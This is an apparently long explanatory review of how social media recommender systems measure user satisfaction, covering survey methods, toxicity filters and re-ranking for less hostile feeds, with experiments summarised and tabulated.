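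Companies can also choose the question to get the answer they want. Several platforms told the workshop that they had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing measures of low-quality content. Such a question can give a platform an innocuous reason for a controversial decision to demote content. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked the wording "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. So when a company reports that users prefer a feed with less of some kind of content, it helps to know how many questions the company tried first.

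Very few users answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict how the rest would have answered. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the basic difficulty as combining a few high-quality questionnaire answers with much more behavioural data. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one solution. Each day, Facebook asks a random selection of viewers how well a video matches their interests. Its engineers reduce the five possible answers to two and train a small model to predict which one a user would give. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's predictions of what the user will do. Facebook then ranks videos with a high predicted match slightly higher.

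Facebook's earlier rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3%, and the new model reached 63.2%. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. In this case, Meta did not lose engagement by asking people what they wanted.

The model is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it picks out. It also relies partly on predictions of behaviour, which may bring back some of the faults the survey was meant to correct. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a paper on ranking short videos, treats such predictions as biased and incomplete stand-ins for satisfaction and checks them against questionnaire answers. Meta describes the model's output as the probability that a user is "satisfied", although the survey question was about interests. The user with an eating disorder who keeps searching for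 dieting videos is interested in them but may not be satisfied with them.

Users who answer satisfaction surveys may differ from those who don't. Bakhshi and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond, defined by age, region and how much they use the platform. This weighting can't correct for differences the platform doesn't record. If irritated users are more likely to dismiss the survey but otherwise resemble everyone else, the results will be too favourable.

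### Retention and overall satisfaction

Retention is the rate at which users come back. The workshop found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. Platforms can increase it further by adding survey predictions and signals of an item's quality, such as whether it appeals to a varied range of people. Cunningham and colleagues consider better quality signals and wider use of surveys about individual items the most promising steps for the near future, though they acknowledge there is no clear public evidence that such surveys improve retention. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models tracked retention, but others did not, depending on the wording and whether the platform counted views or visits.

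Bakhshi and colleagues have since found that answers to their question about returning were better predictors of next-day return than engagement or answers to their other two questions. When they added predicted answers to the ranking, retention and engagement both rose during a 14-day experiment.

Retention is a crude measure of satisfaction, though companies have good reason to care about it. In the model of the two selves, people keep visiting a platform as long as they expect any benefit from it, so the user in the table returns whether their utility is 1 or 10. Some people also return to a platform they dislike because their friends or customers are there.

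The larger platforms ask people how satisfied they are overall, but changes to the ranking barely affect the answers. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by the "meaningful social interactions" they were likely to produce, one of the biggest changes in its history. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5% relative to users who kept the old ranking. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. An internal document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

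Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a ranking change usually shifts broad attitudes, such as well-being or polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much answers normally vary from person to person.) By a conventional calculation, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. A trial with a few hundred users that finds no change in overall satisfaction is therefore only weak evidence that the new ranking didn't reduce it. An average change of 1% could also come from a 10% change for one user in ten and no change for the rest.

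Narrower questions work better. Meta has asked users whether they experienced bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. The answers reveal harassment that automated systems miss, though people may not remember a whole week accurately. In 2020, Instagram found that recent changes had made reported bullying less severe but not less common. Asking only whether people had been bullied would have missed the improvement.

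Researchers outside the big companies have even more trouble getting users to answer surveys. The team behind POPROX, a news recommender with volunteer readers, was considering rewards for completing them, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025). The paper also notes that almost no published research follows users' experience over time, so little is known about how long a change takes to have an effect.

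### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared revealed and stated preferences directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based algorithm had chosen for each person and covered the page so the person could not see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each participant both sets, mixed in random order, and asked about every tweet.

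The chronological tweets served as a baseline, because a feed full of angry posts might just reflect whom the user follows. The table shows the algorithm's effect relative to that baseline.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm, in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
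| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets that the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% contained hostility towards a political out-group, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed. Readers liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, and the tweets made them a little happier as well as angrier. But they liked its political choices less than those in the chronological feed.

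Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, but the feed was also more one-sided. Partisanship fell mainly because people saw fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because they saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

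Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had been breaking ties at random. When they put the less hostile tweets first instead, hostility fell a great deal and readers no longer saw more from their own side. The change did not lower user satisfaction on this measure, since it only reordered tweets that users had scored equally. The three-point scale made this easier, because a hundred-point scale would have produced far fewer ties.

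The study has other limits. A real platform can choose from many more than twenty tweets, including civil ones from the other side, and the algorithm had already selected about half of the twenty in this study for engagement. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. They gave each reaction right after reading a tweet, so it may not have lasted.

### Declared values

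A survey about single posts can miss what people want from a feed as a whole. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, found that participants thought about the balance of perspectives across the feed, and that their choices also reflected views about what other people should see. Someone who says a feed should contain more serious news may be expressing an opinion about society, and might not enjoy the feed more if it did.

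Another approach is to ask people about their values and compare the answers with their feeds. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this with 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed, and checked whether users ranked these values highly. A correlation of 1 between the users' order of values and the feed's would mean that the two were the same, and −1 that they were opposite.

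The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation for what the algorithm amplified was −0.15. The algorithm gave the largest boost to posts expressing conformity, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, as the first row of the table shows. In a replication, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

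| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The lower rows suggest an explanation. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. X's 2023 code weighted predicted replies 27 times as heavily as likes, so a Democrat who argues with conservative posts may see more of them and argue more. Epstein and colleagues say they have not tested this causally. The evidence on replies is also thin, because only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 reactions they recorded from 149 people were replies.

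Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* overstates the study's findings in saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That may be true of some replies, but the likes and reposts suggest the opposite. The algorithm has also changed since. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait. Bier said X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts a fifteenfold boost, which cut ragebait to roughly a tenth of its previous level.

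Declared values are very different from satisfaction. A user who ranks caring above everything else may open X to read about football and be happy with a feed that expresses no caring. A low correlation therefore does not establish that anyone is dissatisfied, but it does suggest that engagement is a poor guide to what people care about. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) similarly found no correlation between the order of feeds ranked by users' chosen values and the order of their engagement feeds. Epstein also told 404 Media that ranking by values could create echo chambers.

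### How the measure can decide the verdict

Whether a change to a recommender system appears to help or harm users can depend on how their satisfaction is measured. Suppose Twitter had switched everyone to a chronological feed in 2023 to reduce hostility. Its own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so the switch would have looked worse for users by that measure. Satisfaction would have fallen by only 0.06 SD based on what participants in Milli's study said about all their tweets, but risen by 0.18 SD based on what they said about political tweets, which the change was meant to target.

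Stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of satisfaction, because people may not act on them. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* reports that most Americans say they want accurate, nuanced and friendly content, yet such content rarely goes viral. Inertia sometimes explains the gap. An internal Meta document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure is clearly the true share of people who would rather not see like counts.

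Survey measures of satisfaction can also conflict. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more. With the second kind, they felt their time was better spent, found the recommendations more helpful, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A platform that replaced sensational political opinion with even-handed reporting could therefore find that its users enjoyed it less but were better off. Researchers who test an ethical change should decide which of these measures they mean by satisfaction before they see the results.

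## Removing items on ethical grounds, and the effect on users

The bluntest way to make recommendations more ethical is to use an ethical filter, which removes items on moral grounds even if the system predicts that the user will like them. Whether this makes recommendations worse for users, and by how much, depends on what the filter removes, what replaces it, and how accurate the system's predictions were.

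### Three designs

Souali, El Afia and Faizi (2011) were concerned about recommendations that clash with local culture. Their solution, as Milano and colleagues describe it, is an "ethical database" of a region's generally accepted norms, which screens recommendations made there. This requires no effort from users, but people in the same region often disagree, and the database applies the majority's view to everyone. If most people in a region disapprove of alcohol, the filter will also hide wine from the minority who drink it.

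In *I should not recommend it to you*, Tang and Winoto (2016) proposed letting users set the ethical filter themselves. The lower layer of their system is an ordinary recommender, which picks items the user is likely to enjoy. The upper layer screens those items against ethical preferences that the user sets and can change. A parent might tighten the filter to choose a film for the whole family, then loosen it once the children are in bed.

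Tang and Winoto based the proposal on a pilot study with 111 participants. They varied several morally relevant features of potentially harmful content in films, books and games, then asked how appropriate it would be to recommend the items to teenagers and to adult couples. Participants had ethical views about the items and were more averse to some kinds of content than to others. Their judgments also differed considerably by gender, which favours individual settings over a regional database.

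The abstract mentions no measure of satisfaction after filtering. Participants judged what was fit to recommend to particular audiences. Someone who thinks a violent game is unsuitable for teenagers may still be annoyed when it disappears from their own list. Tang and Winoto believe that users will trust a system more if its recommendations seem ethically appropriate. This is plausible, but the pilot study doesn't establish it.

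Paraschakis's papers, published between 2016 and 2018, mainly concern online shops. According to Milano and colleagues, they locate the ethical problems in five practices: profiling users, publishing data, designing algorithms, designing interfaces, and experimenting on users. Paraschakis proposes adjustable controls that would let shoppers decide how the system uses their personal data, opt out of A/B tests, and remove the effects of marketing bias or censorship from their recommendations. The last control is almost the opposite of an ethical filter, since it lets users undo some of the platform's own filtering.

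### How a filter changes a ranking

To filter items, a person or a classifier first labels each one, often with a number for how objectionable it is. The system removes every item whose number is above a threshold, then fills each gap with the highest-ranked item that is still permitted. If the filter runs at the end, as in Tang and Winoto's design, the system needs spare candidates, or the user will get a shorter list.

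Removing items can never raise the highest predicted score among the items available to recommend, because every item that remains was already available. The same is true of the highest total predicted score for a list of ten items.

However, actual satisfaction can rise because the system chooses items by their predicted scores, which may be wrong. Suppose a filter removes item X and the system shows item Y instead. Both columns of scores use a scale from 0 to 1.

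| Item | Predicted appeal | Reported satisfaction | Over-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (removed) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Y (replacement) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Removing X lowers the predicted appeal by 0.1 but raises satisfaction by 0.3. An engineer who looked only at the predictions would conclude that the filter had made the user worse off. In general,

change in satisfaction = change in prediction + (over-prediction of X − over-prediction of Y)

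which here is −0.1 + (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.3. The change in prediction is never positive, so the user benefits only if the system overestimated the removed item by more than its replacement, and by enough to outweigh the gap between their predicted scores. This can easily happen when the system predicts clicks and the filter removes things that people click on but dislike.

The argument depends on the system making mistakes. If the system predicted satisfaction perfectly, it would already have shown Y, and a filter could only leave the user equally satisfied or less so. A platform that knew it was overestimating users' satisfaction with a type of item could also correct the scores, which would keep the items of that type that a user does value. Satisfaction alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer a filter to better predictions. The stronger reasons are usually that an item harms somebody else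 or violates a right. Prediction errors then affect how much, if anything, users lose when the platform removes it.

The loss in satisfaction also depends on the next-best permitted item. If Y were unavailable and the next item had a predicted appeal of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.3, removing X would lower satisfaction by 0.1. A social media feed with 1,700 candidates usually has a good substitute for any one post, whereas a small film catalogue may not. Users with unusual tastes can lose much more than the average user. A filter for graphic violence has very little effect on most viewers' satisfaction, but it may remove nearly everything a horror fan wants to watch.

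Labelling errors make removal worse for users. Suppose that 50 posts out of 1,000 are hateful, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 4% of the other 950. The filter removes 45 hateful posts and 38 harmless ones. Users lose the harmless posts for no ethical benefit, and they still see five hateful ones. A stricter threshold might catch those five, but it would probably remove more harmless posts too.

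### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested a toxicity filter on real feeds in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In the summer of 2022, they recruited 742 social media users, mostly through Twitter ads aimed at Americans on desktop computers. Each participant installed a browser extension. For the first two weeks, it only recorded activity. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 of the participants, while the other 351 continued to see everything. The researchers had told participants that the extension might change their pages, but not that it would hide toxic content.

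A classifier called Detoxify gave each text a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the share of human raters who would call it toxic. The raters' definition of toxic covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, usually in less than half a second, and the posts underneath moved up. The extension hid about 7% of all content, which reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

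This is a fairly strict filter, since most raters may see nothing toxic in a post that scores 0.35. Small changes to the threshold can also have odd results. Another classifier, Perspective, gave 0.29 to a post whose author said they hated Mondays. A threshold of 0.3 would keep that post, but the threshold of 0.2 that one of the researchers gave in a later summary for ProMarket would remove it. Detoxify can recognise some insults that contain no abusive words, such as "Women are not as smart as men", which scored 0.63. But its developer acknowledges that swearing can push scores too high. The extension also removed some posts that weren't toxic, because hiding a toxic reply in a Twitter thread also hid the replies that followed it.

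| Effect of the filter | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Advertisements per day | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%) | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

The advertising figures include any advertisements that the extension hid, so they reflect how much people scrolled. The fall on Twitter is only marginally significant. People's likes and posts changed much less than the number of comment sections they opened. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that users may be willing to read toxic content without wanting to endorse it in public.

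An index of nine kinds of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms. When the researchers accounted for the similarity of each person's behaviour from day to day, this fall was significant only at the 10% level, although the fall on Facebook was still significant at the usual 5% level. Engagement fell by about 0.09 standard deviations among users who had seen more toxic content than the median participant before the filter began, and barely changed among the rest.

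Much of the time lost by the three filtered platforms went to competitors. The estimated losses on those platforms add up to about 2.3 minutes per day, while participants spent 1.8 more minutes per day on 38 other websites, mainly social media sites such as Reddit. The researchers put the lost advertising revenue at roughly $440 over the six weeks. That is a small amount for 742 people, but the equivalent loss would be noticeable to a platform with billions of users, which might be reluctant to filter unless its rivals did too.

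The fall in users' own toxicity benefits the people who would have received those comments. It may have happened because participants had fewer hostile comments to answer. The extension never hid what participants wrote, so the fall isn't a direct result of the hiding. At the end of the study, the two groups gave similar toxicity ratings to seven sample comments, so the filter doesn't seem to have changed what people considered acceptable.

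*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a related experiment in which some users of a platform saw randomly drawn posts instead of personalised ones. They shared 20% fewer toxic posts over a month, and those most interested in toxic content shared 34% fewer. Part of this drop occurs because people can't share posts they never see. The effect also depends on what replaces the personalised posts. Users who normally saw the least toxic content saw three more toxic posts in the random feed than the ten or so they would have seen in their personalised feed.

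### Engagement, satisfaction and welfare

The fall in engagement doesn't show that the filter made users worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that people may hate coming across toxic posts but be unable to resist the comments underneath. *Toxic Content and Engagement* (Rizzi and Stalinski, 2025) also distinguishes engagement with such posts from satisfaction.

The field experiment provides little evidence about satisfaction. Only about half of the participants answered the final survey, which asked how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to keep the extension for another month. The two groups' average answers differed by 13 cents, with a margin of error of about 57 cents. There was also no detectable effect on well-being, but the margin of error was about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, so the survey could have missed a noticeable increase or decrease.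 Slightly more of the filtered group stayed to the end of the study (91%, against 87.5%), so there is no sign that the filter drove people away.

To separate engagement from welfare, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 American adults. They told participants they were hiring someone to transcribe 100 social media posts, and gave them two posts for practice. The first post was the same for everyone, and the second was one of four: a statement of hatred towards Black people, the same sentence about Mondays, an obscene insult, or a milder remark that the reader was "very misguided".

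Participants could click to see three comments under the post, although this earned them nothing. The researchers measured engagement by these clicks. They then asked participants how much they would want to be paid for the full job. The lowest bidder would get the job and be paid the second-lowest bid, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate. If toxic posts make people better off, those who have just read one should accept less money to read more of them.

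| Effect compared with the milder version | Hateful post | Obscene insult |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who opened the comments | +9.4 percentage points | +2.8 points (not significant) |
| Payment demanded | +$0.62 | +$0.03 (not significant) |
| Entertainment rating, out of 100 | 24 instead of 35 | 39 instead of 34 |

The hateful post resembles item X in the earlier example. It attracted more clicks, but people found it less entertaining and wanted more money to read similar posts. Removing it would probably reduce engagement but improve users' experience. The obscene insult was slightly more entertaining than the polite version, so removing it might leave users a little less satisfied. Detoxify's tendency to overrate the toxicity of swearing is therefore more of a problem, because the harmless posts it is most likely to remove are of a kind that some people enjoy.

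The extra payment people demanded for reading hateful posts is at best suggestive evidence that such posts make them worse off. It is about 5% of the average demand of $13.61, and it is no longer significant without the pilot participants or without those who misunderstood the instructions. In the abstract of the paper's May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues keep the finding that toxic content makes people curious but no longer mention welfare. The evidence that toxic posts fail to make people better off is stronger. Transcribing strangers' posts for money also differs considerably from scrolling through a feed that includes one's friends.

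### An unexpected effect on mental health

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, found that filtering toxic posts out of people's feeds made their mental health worse. They used a similar extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, with a threshold of 0.33, and ran the experiment during the 2024 American election campaign and again in 2025. The toxic share of what people saw fell from nearly 8% to almost nothing. For half of the filtered group, the extension also hid posts that portrayed opponents as inferior or less than human, but this made no clear difference to the results.

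Half of the control group saw every post. For the other half, the extension hid posts at random, at a rate similar to the toxicity filter's. Comparing the toxicity filter with random hiding shows whether hiding toxic posts has a different effect from hiding any posts.

Before the experiment and six weeks into it, participants answered standard questionnaires on the symptoms of anxiety and depression. The analysis covers 664 people.

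| Effect of hiding toxic posts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anxiety and depression symptoms combined | +0.15 SD |
| Anxiety symptoms | +0.13 SD |
| Depression symptoms | +0.16 SD |
| People with at least moderate symptoms of either | +12.1 percentage points |
| Loneliness | +0.34 SD |

The combined effect has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations. On the questionnaires' own scales, anxiety rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression by about 1 point out of 27. The researchers compare this with a trial of the mindfulness app Headspace, which reduced a similar index by 0.46 standard deviations in four weeks, about three times the size of the filter's effect. Symptoms were still 0.13 standard deviations higher at twelve weeks, although fewer people answered that survey and the estimate is less precise.

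Random hiding did not worsen symptoms, and the toxicity filter still looked harmful (+0.20 standard deviations) when compared only with random hiding. Results were similar during and outside the election campaign. There is also no sign that people turned to more toxic content elsewhere. Participants did not report moving to their phones, where the extension could not work, and the extra time they spent on other websites in the 2022 experiment did not go to more toxic ones.

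The researchers think people missed the social information in toxic posts. A friend's furious post about an election is unpleasant to read, but the user learns from it what the friend cares about and what people are arguing about. Loneliness changed more than any other side effect. The harm was larger for people who saw more posts from personal accounts, as opposed to pages and public figures, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics. The filter also hid more political posts from users' own side than from the other. On Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts favoured the user's own party, only 11% clearly favoured the other, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

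This explanation is reasonable but less well established than the main result. The researchers did not randomly assign people to have more friends in their feeds, so people who had more may also differ in other ways. The loneliness figure comes only from the second round of the experiment, and it falls to 0.21 when the researchers include later answers from the first round.

The main result also has limits. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are in the analysis, though the filter doesn't seem to have affected who dropped out. All participants used social media on desktop computers, and 31% already had at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. The result doesn't contradict the 2022 experiment, whose well-being survey was too imprecise to rule out an effect of this size.

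Both experiments also hid posts from participants whose friends could still read and discuss them, so participants may have felt left out. If a platform removed the same posts for everybody, there would be no such discussion to miss, and people might write fewer toxic posts, so the effect on loneliness could be smaller. Only an experiment by a platform, perhaps on whole groups of friends, could show whether this is so.

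The findings complicate the argument that filters help users by removing over-predicted items, because that argument relies on scoring each item's satisfaction separately. People may dislike every hostile post they read and still feel more isolated once all such posts are gone. A survey about the feed might not reveal this, since the filtered group was no more likely than the control group to say, when asked, that anything about social media had changed during the study.

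Platforms may still have reason to remove toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite evidence that online hate speech contributes to violence against minorities, and that reducing it can prevent hate crimes. The targets of abuse are stakeholders too, and their safety may justify some loss to readers, but platforms have to weigh that loss. The researchers suggest putting a warning on toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions. They did not test either idea, and a warning would protect the reader but not the person the post insults.

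### Objections to filters

Whoever controls an ethical filter can misuse it. Milano and colleagues point out that such a filter would be controversial if a government used it to restrict access to politically sensitive content. The regional database is particularly vulnerable because a government that compiles the list of "generally accepted" norms can add a norm against criticising the government. A company could likewise hide a competitor's products or embarrassing news and claim to have done so on ethical grounds.

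The toxicity experiments strengthen this objection. The researchers hid posts smoothly because visible gaps might have affected people's behaviour, and the filtered group reported no more change than anyone else. A censor would also want removals to go unnoticed, and users can't appeal against a removal they don't know about.

The objection counts against secret rules that nobody can challenge, but not against all filters, since hardly anyone wants a feed full of spam. A platform could publish its rule and leave a marker wherever it removes something. The extension in the mental health study left markers for Facebook comments, replacing them with the words "Deleted comment", but only because hiding them completely had proved unreliable.

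Letting users set their own filters takes this power away from governments and companies in principle, but gives users more work. Under Paraschakis's proposal, a shopper would have to decide on profiling, data sharing, filtering and experiments, possibly for every shop. Most people will probably keep the default settings, as Instagram users did with like counts. The company that sets the default would then still choose the filter for most users, but could say that users had chosen it themselves.

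Opting out has other drawbacks. Recommender systems learn about each user partly from other users' behaviour, so if enough people refuse profiling or testing, the recommendations may get worse for everyone. People who refuse may also gain little privacy, because the system can often build a fairly accurate profile of them from other people's data.

The settings can also reveal sensitive facts about a user to the platform. Someone who blocks alcohol may be religious, pregnant or recovering from an addiction, and someone who blocks stories about miscarriage may have had one. Milano and colleagues note that an outsider who sees a person's recommendations may also be able to infer sensitive facts from them. If a topic is noticeably missing, its absence could be as informative as the items that appear.

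One way to protect users is to filter pages on their own computers, as the browser extensions did. The platforms in the 2022 experiment couldn't tell what the extension was hiding. But the extension had to send each text to the researchers' server for scoring, so participants had to trust the researchers instead of the platform. A classifier that ran entirely on the user's device would avoid sending the texts to anyone, but the platform's recommender still wouldn't learn from the filtering. After six weeks of filtering, the platforms were still sending the filtered group as much toxic content as everyone else.

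## Reordering feeds for the sake of society, and the effect on users

A platform can make a feed less hostile by moving some posts down and others up, without removing any. This is less restrictive than an ethical filter, because users who keep scrolling will still reach the demoted posts. It is also more flexible, because the platform can promote posts that might do some good. Whether reordering is worthwhile depends on how much society gains and how much users lose, and both are hard to measure.

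### Measuring society's interest

Many experiments on feeds and politics measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers ask participants to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own side 75 and the other 35 has a gap of 40.

The gap can narrow because people like their opponents more or because they like their own party less. The second change is less clearly good for society, so it helps to report the two ratings separately. Political scientists disagree about how much affective polarization matters. Some link it to weaker support for democratic norms, while others find little evidence that it leads to undemocratic attitudes or political violence.

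Another measure is the share of toxic posts in the feed. A classifier can calculate this without a survey, but the result describes what people see, not how it affects them. Classifiers also tend to rate swearing as more toxic than it is, which can distort the result. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) lists some posts on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, that the classifier Perspective labelled as toxic. One was by a user swearing with joy because somebody had improved the interface of the graphics program Blender.

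Brady and colleagues also measured whether a feed gives people an accurate picture of what others find acceptable. They asked participants to rate how appropriate it is to post toxic political content, and to guess how other people on Bluesky would rate it, on a scale from −50 to 50. If participants' own ratings average −30 and one participant guesses that others would say −10, that participant overestimates other people's tolerance of such content by 20 points.

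Researchers can compare the mix of news outlets in a feed with a target mix. Suppose the target is 25% left-leaning, 50% moderate and 25% right-leaning, and a user's news posts are 60%, 30% and 10%. The differences are 35, 20 and 15 points. Half their sum is 35, so 35% of this user's news posts would have to come from a different group of outlets to match the target. Someone still has to choose the target and decide which outlets count as moderate.

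### Switching the algorithm off

The changes tested in the best-known early experiments depended little on what each post said. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram. They put posts in chronological order, reduced reshared posts, removed political advertisements, and showed people less from sources that shared their politics. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes affected polarization. The chronological feed did reduce engagement, with no measurable benefit to society.

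*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason for these results. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American X users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

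Turning it on raised an engagement index by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off did not move opinions back, and the fall in engagement (0.06 standard deviations) was not significant at the 5% level. Neither change had a clear effect on affective polarization or well-being.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect of the algorithm persists because it changes whom people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. If the researchers' explanation is right, switching an algorithm off after years of use is a poor test of how it has affected people, though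 still a fair test of what a platform could achieve by switching it off today.

### From labels to a new order

A re-ranker can be more precise than a chronological feed because it responds to what each post says. A language model reads the post and labels it, for instance with a number between 0 and 1 for how hostile it is. The system uses the label to adjust the post's score and then sorts the posts again:

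new score = old score − λ × hostility

The weight λ determines how much predicted engagement the platform will give up to reduce hostility. If λ is small, posts switch places only when their original scores are close. If it is very large, hostile posts go to the bottom no matter how much the user would like them.

Researchers outside the platform can't see the scores it used to rank the posts. Their browser extensions receive the posts in order, so they have to move posts by a fixed rule or sort them by label alone. A platform could make finer adjustments, such as leaving a slightly hostile post near the top because the user would find it unusually interesting. Experiments with extensions may therefore overstate what users would lose if a platform reordered their feeds with well-tuned adjustments.

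Some re-rankers promote bridging content, which people on different sides of a political divide value. One way to find it is to predict each side's reaction and use the lower of the two:

bridging score = min(value to Democrats, value to Republicans)

A post that scores 5 with Democrats and 1 with Republicans gets a final score of 1, while a post that scores 3 with both gets 3. Their averages are the same, but only the second has some appeal to both sides. X's Community Notes, which adds users' corrections and context to posts, uses a similar idea.

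Another method is to look for kinds of writing that tend to make political discussion constructive. Stray and colleagues used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to score posts for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. One of their algorithms sorted posts by the average of these six scores. Another also subtracted points for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and for toxicity:

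score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

The subtraction can change the order, as this invented example shows.

| Post | Bridging | Divisive rhetoric | Toxicity | Score without subtraction | Score with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-argued attack on "greedy landlords" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A tenant's polite question about rent control | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

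The attack ranks first on bridging alone because it contains more reasoning, but the question ranks first once the system subtracts the other two scores. The labels can be wrong here too. Stray and colleagues dropped a nuance classifier after finding that it mostly detected long comments.

### Demoting hostile political posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) showed that a re-ranker could affect polarization within days. The 1,256 American X users who completed the ten-day experiment in the summer of 2024 used a browser extension that left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it demoted hostile political posts for some participants and added more of them for others. Each treatment had its own control group.

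A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the changes began. Demoting these posts reduced participants' exposure to them by 91%, while the other treatment increased it by 23%.

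| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, during use | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger during use, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness during use, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Share of posts liked | 4.15% instead of 4.96% (not significant) | 5.46% instead of 4.48% (not significant) |
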